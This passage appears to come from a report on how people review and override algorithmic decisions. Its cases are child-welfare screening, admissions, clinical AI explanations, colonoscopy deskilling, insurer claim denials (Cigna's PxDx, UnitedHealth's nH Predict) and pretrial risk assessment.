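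The workers did pay attention to the tool. Among cases whose recalculated score called for the mandatory label, they had investigated 58 per cent before the tool arrived and investigated 71 per cent afterwards, although their overall investigation rate stayed at around 45 per cent. But they did not follow it blindly:

- Workers investigated 66 per cent of all cases that the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those that had the label by mistake.
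- Where the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of cases in which the score was too low and about 30 per cent of the others.
- Cases that should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to lead to an investigation whatever the screen showed, even if the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

Workers were better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. They still investigated more than half of the families with a false mandatory label, though some of those families may have needed a visit for other reasons.

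A recalculated score is what the tool should have displayed, but it can still be wrong about a child, so De-Arteaga and colleagues also looked at what happened after the investigations. Among cases with displayed scores between 11 and 15, the county offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. This suggests that the workers had recognised real problems. But the comparison leaves out families whom nobody investigated, and the same gap makes bail decisions hard to evaluate.

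The workers heard the call and could open the county's records on the family, which still held the correct history where the tool had registered a zero. They also had time to look and had learned to judge such cases before the tool existed. The tool gave them a score but no reasons or inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues think displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have led workers to trust the summary and stop opening the records.

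The workers compensated for the fault, though they apparently never identified it. They may not have needed to notice that any particular score was wrong, because someone who forms a view from the call and the records, and then gives the score some weight, will often decide well even when the score is wrong.

The study was retrospective, so it cannot show which of these advantages mattered most. It also concerns a kind of error that is unusually easy to catch, because the correct information was available on another screen. A loan officer whose screen draws on the same faulty database as the model would see the same zeros. And if a model has accurate data but has learned a wrong pattern from them, no discrepancy in the records will reveal the error.

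### Two scores for the same applicant

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts in college admissions would decide differently if an algorithm had given the same person another score. College admissions are outside health, finance and justice, but this question is difficult to test on patients or defendants. Deliberately giving some people a worse score would be unethical, so the researchers built two models that were about equally good.

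Both models predicted whether a highly selective American university would admit an applicant, but one learned from a single year of past decisions and the other from two. They gave different scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, to 73 per cent of the 19,545 applicants in the experiment. For each applicant, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random.

Where the two scores differed, the university admitted about 4.4 per cent of applicants whose officers saw the higher score and 4.0 per cent of those whose officers saw the lower one. This difference could easily be due to chance, and larger gaps between the scores had no consistent effect. Lee and colleagues conclude that the decisions largely did not depend on which score the officers saw.

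The result rules out that officers mechanically follow the score, but the score could still have a modest influence. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends to an increase of about one percentage point, which would mean about a quarter more admissions among applicants who happened to get the higher score.

The officers could also read recommendation letters, which neither model had as input. The university presented the score as a rough guide to where to direct attention, and set no cut-off. These conditions may explain why the score had so little influence, but Lee and colleagues did not vary them. They also cannot tell whether officers used the score while discounting small differences or ignored it, which would have avoided its errors but lost any benefit when it was right. Admissions decisions have no agreed right answer, so the experiment could not measure correction or false override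 rates.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Recent regulatory guidance has called for AI models to explain their outputs, in the hope that this will limit the harm from their mistakes. A trial published by Jabbour and colleagues in 2023 gave early reason to doubt that it will. They showed clinicians descriptions of nine patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked about three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, 226 clinicians saw an AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

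Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reports that a standard model made clinicians more accurate, and that explanations increased the benefit. A systematically biased model made clinicians less accurate, and explanations did not significantly help, even though they pointed to the problem. They highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

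*Nature Medicine* published a more recent dermatology study in August 2026. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of that study, describes two experiments. In the first, 623 members of the public each judged whether the mole in each of 12 photographs was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI classified ten of the 12 correctly. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and confidence level, and some also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from a large language model.

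| What members of the public saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The more a format helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong. In signal detection terms, the explanations seem to have made people readier to accept the AI's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

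Written explanations can still be useful to someone checking a mole at home. If the effects stayed the same, they would work better than the prediction alone as long as the AI was right more than about 58 per cent of the time. But they are a poor choice for an organisation that employs a reviewer specifically to catch the AI's errors.

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, describes expertise as a "firewall". According to the article, experts check an explanation against what they already know, while novices can treat it as part of the evidence.

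The physicians' firewall against wrong AI advice is less impressive than it sounds, because they had little accuracy to lose. Their first choice of diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time without the AI and about 33 per cent with it, although the AI itself was right in about 79 per cent of cases. So in more than half of the cases where the AI was right, they did not put its answer first. Many did include it in their top three, which contained the correct diagnosis 16 per cent of the time without the AI and about 60 per cent with it. They may have resisted wrong advice partly because they were cautious about all advice.

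A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence that expertise helps, because the students did the same task and relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. But the measure of deference is weak. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong, and each physician saw only two or three such cases. Someone who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5 per cent of the time would be labelled deferential about three times in four. This may also partly explain why deferential participants did worse before they saw the AI's advice.

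Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article, that physicians' accuracy improved most when they saw the AI's prediction alone and least when they saw written explanations, though the difference between these two formats could be due to chance. The written explanations did make physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely, which might help them decide when to ask a colleague.

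Other studies of medical images differ on whether explanations help the reviewer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. An AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent, and highlighting the relevant areas raised it only to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant further gain. But *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports a benefit from explanations that resemble a dermatologist's. The form of an explanation may therefore matter as much as whether one is given.

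### Explanations that a reviewer can check

One way to judge an explanation is to ask whether it would be different if the output were wrong. The language model in the dermatology study wrote its explanations to fit a diagnosis another model had already made. When the diagnostic model mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, the language model wrote that the mole's two halves did not match in shape. It rarely invented features, but it often cited criteria that the image met only partly or unclearly. An explanation that is equally convincing for right and wrong diagnoses can't help the reviewer tell them apart.

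The highlighted X-rays in Jabbour's trial looked different when the model was biased, but that was not enough, because a clinician still had to recognise what the highlighting meant and conclude that the prediction was unreliable. An explanation needs to reveal the error in a form that the reviewer can understand.

When an explanation of a loan decision cites "monthly income of €900, from the March payslip", the reviewer can open the payslip or phone the employer. That explanation is useful mainly because it leads to independent information, whereas "the applicant's spending pattern indicates elevated risk" gives the reviewer nothing to look up. Even the specific explanation would not reveal whether the model puts too much weight on income.

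Asking reviewers to make their own comparisons does not guarantee success. Xu and colleagues suggest that systems for the public might show similar images instead of a narrative, because this encourages active comparison. But in their results, similar images did more harm than the prediction alone when the AI was wrong.

### Keeping the skill to disagree

Reviewers also need to be able to judge a case without the machine, and they may lose that ability if they rarely use it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021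 and then used it on some days but not others.

Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had an average of almost 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

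However, the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but included more men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. In her critique *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) argues that differences between the patients probably still affected the result. She also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent on the inspection, which could strongly affect what they found. Sánchez suggests seasonal variation as another possible cause.

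Two further details make the result harder to interpret. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. With AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, less than they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues argue that earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. But busier clinics or a different mix of patients could also have lowered detection both with and without AI. The study found no fall in detection of advanced adenomas or cancers, which are more serious, though there were too few cancers to draw much from that.

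A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), reached a different result. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI and after its removal. The researchers measured the share of patients found to have at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For the six experienced doctors, the rate did not change significantly. It was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The figures do not exclude a real fall of up to about five percentage points.

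The two studies may both be right. When the Polish doctors worked without AI, they were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. A reviewer who works with AI every day is closer to the Polish doctors. *Reply to Henry and East*, a 2026 letter about another long-term study, says doctors in that study maintained their performance without AI, but it too urges caution. In a reply to letters about their study, the Polish researchers called it hypothesis-generating and said trials must determine whether the effect is real.

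One of those letters, published under the same title as the Polish study, disputes whether a decline would necessarily be bad. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call it "skill reallocation". If software reliably finds growths, doctors might reasonably concentrate on exposing more of the bowel wall or deciding what to do about each growth. They argue that this becomes unsafe when hospitals do not preserve the skills doctors need if the software fails or misleads them. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. The separate audits seem especially useful, because good results with AI could hide a decline in doctors' ability to find what it misses.

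People who have never worked without an automated tool may be a greater concern. The Allegheny call workers learned their job before the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether later recruits would be as good at correcting its errors. Colonoscopy trials have not answered the equivalent question. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of randomised trials, reports that none of the trials it covered retested doctors without AI. The Norwegian trial retested seven inexperienced doctors without AI and found no significant change from before they used it, but three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

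## Time and workload in insurance claims and clinical alerts

A skilled reviewer with the full record in front of her still needs time to read it. Her employer decides how much she gets when it decides how many reviewers to hire:

minutes per case = reviewers × minutes each spends reviewing ÷ cases

Suppose a health insurer's software proposes 2,400 refusals a day, and ten doctors each spend six hours a day checking them. Together they have 3,600 minutes, or a minute and a half per refusal. If the number of refusals doubles and staffing doesn't, they have 45 seconds. The times in this table are invented, but they show how quickly staffing costs rise as the checks become more thorough.

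| What the doctor does | Time per case | Doctors needed for 2,400 cases a day | Errors she could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms without opening the file | 1 second | 1, for 40 minutes | None |
| Compares the diagnosis and treatment codes | 20 seconds | 3 | A mistyped code |
| Reads the treating doctor's notes | 4 minutes | 27 | A reason for treatment that the codes leave out |
| Reads the notes and phones the treating doctor | 15 minutes | 100 | A fact that nobody wrote down |

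The ten doctors could read the notes in 900 of the 2,400 cases if they confirmed the rest without opening them. If they chose the 900 at random and recognised half the errors in them, they would correct about 19 per cent of all errors. Even if they recognised every error in those 900, they would correct only 37.5 per cent.

### PxDx: 300,000 refusals in 100 hours

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, adopted a claims process called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) more than a decade ago. The newsroom ProPublica investigated it with The Capitol Forum, using internal documents and interviews with former employees. Software compared each claim with a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. It marked mismatches for refusal and sent them to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. According to former employees, the medical directors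 then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said.

The documents show that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year. Even if she had done nothing else for eight hours every weekday, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim. Spending three minutes on each of her claims would have required about 18 full-time doctors.

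Cigna had a financial reason not to hire more reviewers. Former executives told ProPublica that refusing a claim after review by a nurse and then a doctor can cost a few hundred dollars. For cheap tests, Cigna had found it less expensive to pay the claim. In 2014, the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list of those its system flagged for refusal. It estimated that it would refuse 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal. If a proper review costs $200, reviewing those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the refusals would have saved.

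Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that the process lets doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said that these reviews happen after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. A spokesperson told Becker's that the company "categorically" disagreed with the description (*Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*). Part of Cigna's account is compatible with what the former employees said, since Cigna can use the same list to pay matching claims automatically and refuse the others. Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers.

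Refusing claims without review might do little harm if the list were nearly always right. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built PxDx, said it identified only claims Cigna had a right to refuse. Two former Cigna doctors disagreed and said the claims reached them without basic information such as the patient's gender. No published figure shows how often the list was wrong.

More time would not necessarily have been enough. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that showed Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

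### What the court has decided about PxDx

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The most important ruling so far is the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge mostly assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law.

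The plaintiffs' health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that PxDx met this requirement. The judge held that the plans' plain language did not allow software to make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also considered a California statute that allows only a licensed, competent clinician to refuse treatment as unnecessary. He reasoned that if doctors spend 1.2 seconds on each request, they cannot even oversee the software. This reasoning goes further than the general legal tests of meaningful involvement because it treats review time as evidence of who made the decision. But no court has yet found that Cigna's doctors worked this way.

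The judge did weigh evidence on one question, whether PxDx had processed three plaintiffs' insurance claims, and Cigna won. A company medical officer swore that it had not, and the plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary, so the judge dismissed their legal claims about the process. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". In an earlier filing quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the company said the lawsuits rested on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of how PxDx works and when Cigna uses it.

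Two plaintiffs remained by August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the two sides proposed a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs to seek permission to represent a wider class of patients. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

### nH Predict: a forecast and a target

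The dispute over UnitedHealth's nH Predict is more about pressure on staff than about how many seconds they spend on each case. The tool belongs to naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that manages care for people with Medicare Advantage plans who leave hospital but still need nursing or rehabilitation. Through these plans, private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that nH Predict compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and estimates how many days of care the person will need.

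In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says that care coordinators, licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, use the forecast to plan for the patient's discharge. A coordinator can approve a longer stay but cannot refuse one, and must refer doubtful cases to a medical director. The director decides according to Medicare's criteria and, the company says, without relying on nH Predict.

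NaviHealth has about 1,500 coordinators for continuing stays and about 122 medical directors. If each coordinator referred one patient a day, each director would have around 12 cases a day and almost 40 minutes for each. At four referrals a day, that would drop to under ten minutes. Ten minutes is still enough to read a patient's notes, unlike 1.2 seconds. The company does not give the number of referrals in its filing, and the directors have other work, so the actual time per case could be shorter.

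A forecast can affect the outcome even if no medical director looks at it. UnitedHealth Group acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs to be in the facility, although the company says the coordinators make the final decision on timing. A patient whose forecast is 15 days may therefore face a possible refusal sooner than an equally ill patient whose forecast is 25 days.

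The plaintiffs allege a more direct influence. According to documents obtained by the news site STAT, naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing-home stays within 3 per cent of the forecast, and narrowed the target to 1 per cent in 2023. Staff who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal, according to an Ars Technica report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. One former case manager said naviHealth had fired her for missing it and for falling behind on paperwork. For a 20-day forecast, 1 per cent is about five hours. If the target applied to each patient, a case manager had almost no room to disagree with the forecast. If it applied to the average across her patients, she could keep one patient longer than forecast only by discharging another earlier than forecast.

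If true, the allegation would undermine the safeguard that coordinators can only approve care, because a coordinator with such a target has a reason to refer patients for refusal as their forecast period of care ends. UnitedHealth denies that naviHealth uses the tool or its reports to refuse care.

There is some evidence that stays became shorter. The American Council on Science and Health's *The AIgorithm That Said No* summarises a peer-reviewed study in which nH Predict reduced the share of stays longer than 30 days by 7.1 percentage points, or 56 per cent. Patients were about as likely as before to enter a nursing facility but left sooner. It is unclear from these figures whether they still needed care when they left.

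### The 2026 rulings

The lawsuit began in Minnesota in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for almost a year of care until he died. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two claims proceed based on the insurance contract, which stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions.

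U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), from March, settled which evidence UnitedHealth must hand over. It includes:

- documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions
- records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined staff who make recommendations about this type of care, back to November 2017
- projected savings on such care from the purchase of naviHealth
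- documents from government investigations, and from the company's own AI Review Board about its oversight of the tool.

The magistrate judge, Shannon Elkins, refused to order the release of the source code, the underlying data or the medical guidelines. That seems reasonable, because personnel records are more likely than code to show whether a coordinator could safely disagree with a forecast.

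Elkins did not resolve whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make coverage decisions. She cited a 2024 Senate report which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth started using naviHealth and its tool together, the increase cannot be attributed to the software alone. A higher refusal rate also does not show that the extra refusals were wrong.

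Later rulings have concerned procedure. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class, and set December 2027 as the date by which the case should be ready for trial. On 1 September, Elkins let UnitedHealth amend its defence and told both sides to propose new dates (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). The new argument is a filed-rate defence, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). This defence generally stops courts from second-guessing prices on file with a regulator by awarding damages, and it does not concern whether a doctor reviewed anyone's case.

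### Why a 90 per cent reversal rate is not a 90 per cent error rate

The original *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth knew its model had "a 90% error rate", and that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. The 90% figure is a reversal rate. Healthcare Finance News reports that the complaint bases it on appeals that reached federal administrative law judges, so it covers only people who pursued their appeals that far.

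Because people who appeal are a self-selected group, their success rate reveals little about the other refusals. Two imaginary insurers that each refuse 1,000 claims show how wide the gap can be:

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 100 | 900 |
| Wrongly refused people who appeal | 50 | 50 |
| Rightly refused people who appeal | 10 | 10 |
| Reversal rate, if every appeal is decided correctly | 83% | 83% |
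| True error rate | 10% | 90% |

The two insurers' appeals look identical, although half the people with a good case appealed at insurer A and only one in 18 did at insurer B, perhaps because insurer B's patients were sicker or its letters more confusing.

Appeal figures give only a wide range for how often insurers wrongly refuse care. Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million of nearly 50 million requests for advance approval in 2023, according to Potter. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of the refusals, and insurers overturned more than 80 per cent of those. So insurers reversed at least 9.6 per cent of all refusals, or roughly 300,000. If every reversal corrected a mistake, the true error rate was between about 10 and 98 per cent, depending on how many of the unappealed refusals were also wrong. The rate could be below 10 per cent, because some appeals succeed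 only after the doctor sends a missing document, and the reviewer may have decided correctly on the information she had.

People with other kinds of insurance appeal less. KFF, a health policy research group, found that patients appealed fewer than 1 per cent of claims refused in 2023 by plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. Insurers overturned 44 per cent of the refusals that were appealed. Cigna expected patients to appeal 5 per cent of PxDx refusals, according to a document that ProPublica saw. Even if all those appeals had succeeded, 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals would have stood.

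Regulators could require blind re-review of a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed, which would be far more informative than any of these numbers.

### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Several American states have responded to these cases by passing laws on who may deny care. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician must make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history. The law applies to "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer in Cigna's position would gain little by arguing that its list is not an algorithm.

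Other states chose different wording. Since September 2025, Texas has barred insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly". Nebraska's law, which took effect in January 2026, only bars refusals based solely on AI, so a quick signature might be enough to comply. Arizona's, in force since mid-2026, requires a medical director to review each refusal individually, using independent medical judgment and without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

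Federal rules for Medicare Advantage require a physician or another suitable professional with relevant expertise to review a refusal based on medical necessity. In February 2024 guidance, Medicare's administrators said that insurers may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end care based on that prediction alone and must look at the patient's current condition.

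Medicare has also begun to use AI for its own approvals. Its WISeR pilot, which started in six states in January 2026, requires advance approval for a short list of treatments that officials consider prone to waste, such as certain skin substitutes and knee operations. Private companies screen the requests with AI, but a licensed clinician must make any refusal. Medicare pays the companies a share of the money they save.

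| Rule | Minimum time per review | Must the reviewer consider the patient's record? | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | None | Yes | Software may not replace the clinician's decision |
| Texas SB 815 | None | Not in the ban on automated refusals | No automated refusals, even in part |
| Arizona HB 2175 | None | Individual review, without a list of what to read | The director's own medical judgment |
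| Medicare Advantage rules | None | Yes, including doctors' notes and recommendations | Relevant expertise |
| WISeR | None | A clinician reviews each proposed refusal | The clinician's company earns more if Medicare spends less |

None of these rules sets a minimum review time or a maximum caseload, but they do set deadlines for decisions. Since January 2026, for example, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to answer most standard requests within seven days and urgent ones within 72 hours. If an insurer receives more requests but doesn't hire more reviewers, it can meet these deadlines only by spending less time on each request.

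Reviewers could easily evade a minimum review time by leaving files open. A duty to consider the record is better, as long as the insurer must also log which documents the reviewer opened. A more important gap may be that these laws protect the clinician's judgment from the software but not from managers who set targets like the one alleged at naviHealth.

Many patients also fall outside the state laws. Federal law generally shields employers' self-funded health plans from state insurance regulation, and Medicare law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, as in the Minnesota case. A December 2025 presidential order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome. Congress was also considering AI legislation when KFF published *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* in May 2026. Arizona's law may be safer from such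 challenges than the others because it regulates what the medical director does, regardless of the insurer's software.

### Alerts that staff learn to dismiss

Hospital staff constantly override automated warnings. A doctor who prescribes two drugs that interact badly will often see a warning on the screen, which she can usually dismiss with a click and a brief reason. Dismissing it is the quickest response, so lack of time leads doctors to override warnings they should heed. Insurance reviewers who lack time make the opposite mistake and approve refusals they should overturn, because agreeing with the software is the quickest way through a batch.

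*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46 and 96 per cent of medication alerts. Expert reviewers judged from 29 to 100 per cent of those overrides appropriate. The range is wide partly because the studies covered different kinds of alert. Overriding a warning about a mild interaction between two common drugs is appropriate far more often than overriding one about a patient's failing kidneys.

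Wong and colleagues (2018) judged 82 per cent of 2,448 alert overrides in intensive care appropriate. Actual or potential harm from a drug followed 16.5 per cent of the inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per cent of the appropriate ones. At those rates, fewer than a fifth of the overrides accounted for more than half of that harm. A hospital that tried to cut its override rate across the board would mostly be discouraging appropriate overrides.

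Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to warnings as their number grows. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that primary care clinicians became about 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit. They were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats. This suggests that clinicians respond to the number and repetition of alerts as well as to the patient.

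Simple learning can explain much of this. A nurse using the Epic Sepsis Model, whose alerts were about 88 per cent false, would learn within a few shifts that most alerts are false. If she dismissed every alert, she would be right about 88 per cent of the time but would miss every real case of sepsis that the alerts had caught. In a laboratory study, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. A nurse who did this, and could not otherwise tell true alerts from false ones, would respond to about 12 per cent of all alerts and ignore about 88 per cent of the true ones.

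Limited time makes the problem worse. Suppose a ward's system produces 50 sepsis alerts in a shift, six of them true, and each takes five minutes to check properly. Checking them all would take more than four hours. If the nurse has one hour, she can check 12, and if she picks them at random she will find one or two of the six real cases on average. If the hospital raises the alert threshold so that there are only 20 alerts, five of them true, she can still check 12 but will find three real cases on average, about twice as many as before, even though the software detects one fewer.

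## Discretion, blame and friction in courts, policing and immigration

American judges who receive advice from a risk assessment tool have much more choice than a nurse with 50 alerts and one free hour. The law gives judges the final decision, no employer can order them to accept a score, and they reject a large share of what the tools recommend. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that the tools have usually done little to reduce money bail or detention before trial because judges so often ignore the advice. Courts are therefore a good place to study how people use overrides when they have real power to do so.

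### What the tools recommend

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until trial, and on what conditions. One possible condition is cash bail, a sum he must deposit with the court before his release. Dozens of American jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which adds up points for a defendant's age and eight facts about his criminal history. It produces one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a flag for the risk of violence.

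Those scores are predictions. The decision-making framework then turns them into a recommendation that reflects local law, resources and tolerance for risk. Two counties can give the same defendant identical scores but opposite recommendations, so a judge who rejects the recommendation may still accept the prediction.

The predictions are only moderately good. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, which scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on how well they tell defendants apart. Roughly, this means that given one defendant who will get into trouble and one who won't, a tool rates the first as riskier 64 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

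Sentencing judges use similar tools, and the leading American case on them is *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two lesser charges after a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. His sentencing report included scores from a commercial tool, COMPAS, which rated him high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when sending him to prison for six years. Loomis objected that he could not examine the tool's secret formula, that its scores described groups rather than him, and that it took his sex into account.

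The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the score. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports that contain a score must also warn judges that, among other things, the formula is secret and some studies suggest it overstates the risk posed by minority offenders. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

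These limits mostly govern what a judge writes down. A judge swayed by the score can still cite the gravity of the crime as the reason for the decision, and may sincerely believe that it was. The ruling also guards only against relying too heavily on a score, and places no requirements on a judge who disregards an accurate one.

### One tool, two opposite disagreements

Two randomised trials show how much difference the PSA makes. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers let judicial officers see it in a random half of first hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* analyses 1,891 of those cases, about 40 per cent of the total. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing.

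| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Cases analysed | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Decision matched the tool, PSA hidden | 70% | 42% |
| Decision matched the tool, PSA shown | 76% | 48% |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended release, hidden / shown | 9% / 7% | 53% / 46% |
| Release where the tool did not recommend it, hidden / shown | 21% / 17% | 5% / 6% |

A judge can agree with a risk assessment without having been influenced by it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who received the PSA in Dane County followed it 70 per cent of the time, but in the trial's own figures, that is how often judges agreed with it when they could not see it. Showing it to them raised agreement by about six percentage points.

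Judges in the two places also departed from the tool in opposite directions. Dane County judges were more lenient than the PSA, rejecting almost half of its recommendations for cash bail even when they saw them. Utah judges were harsher, setting cash bail in about 80 per cent of the cases where the tool recommended release, and in 72 per cent when they could see the recommendation.

To test whether seeing the tool improved decisions in Dane County, the researchers considered two errors: releasing someone who then misses court or gets arrested, and setting cash bail for someone who would have behaved without it. Nobody can observe the second error directly because of the selective labels problem. But random assignment means that both halves of the cases contain about the same share of people who would behave if released. If fewer people were released and behaved in one half, more people in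 that half must have had bail set needlessly. The researchers could therefore compare the two halves without knowing the true error rate of either.

The study found no significant difference. The judges used cash bail almost equally often with the PSA (25.6 per cent) and without it (25.2 per cent), because the PSA prompted about as many bail orders as it prevented. The estimates also did not suggest that judges knew which recommendations to reject.

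Always following the tool would probably have been worse, because it would have led to more needless bail. Given the same facts, Llama 3, an old open-weight language model, also made harsher decisions than the judges. For missed court dates, the evidence favours the judges only if one considers a needless bail order at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who fails to appear. Below that ratio, the evidence is inconclusive.

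*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the final report on the trial, confirms that the tool changed decisions without improving results. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of a new arrest, release without cash bail fell from 58 to 45 per cent. Yet 28 per cent of all defendants in the PSA group were accused of a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27 per cent in the group without it.

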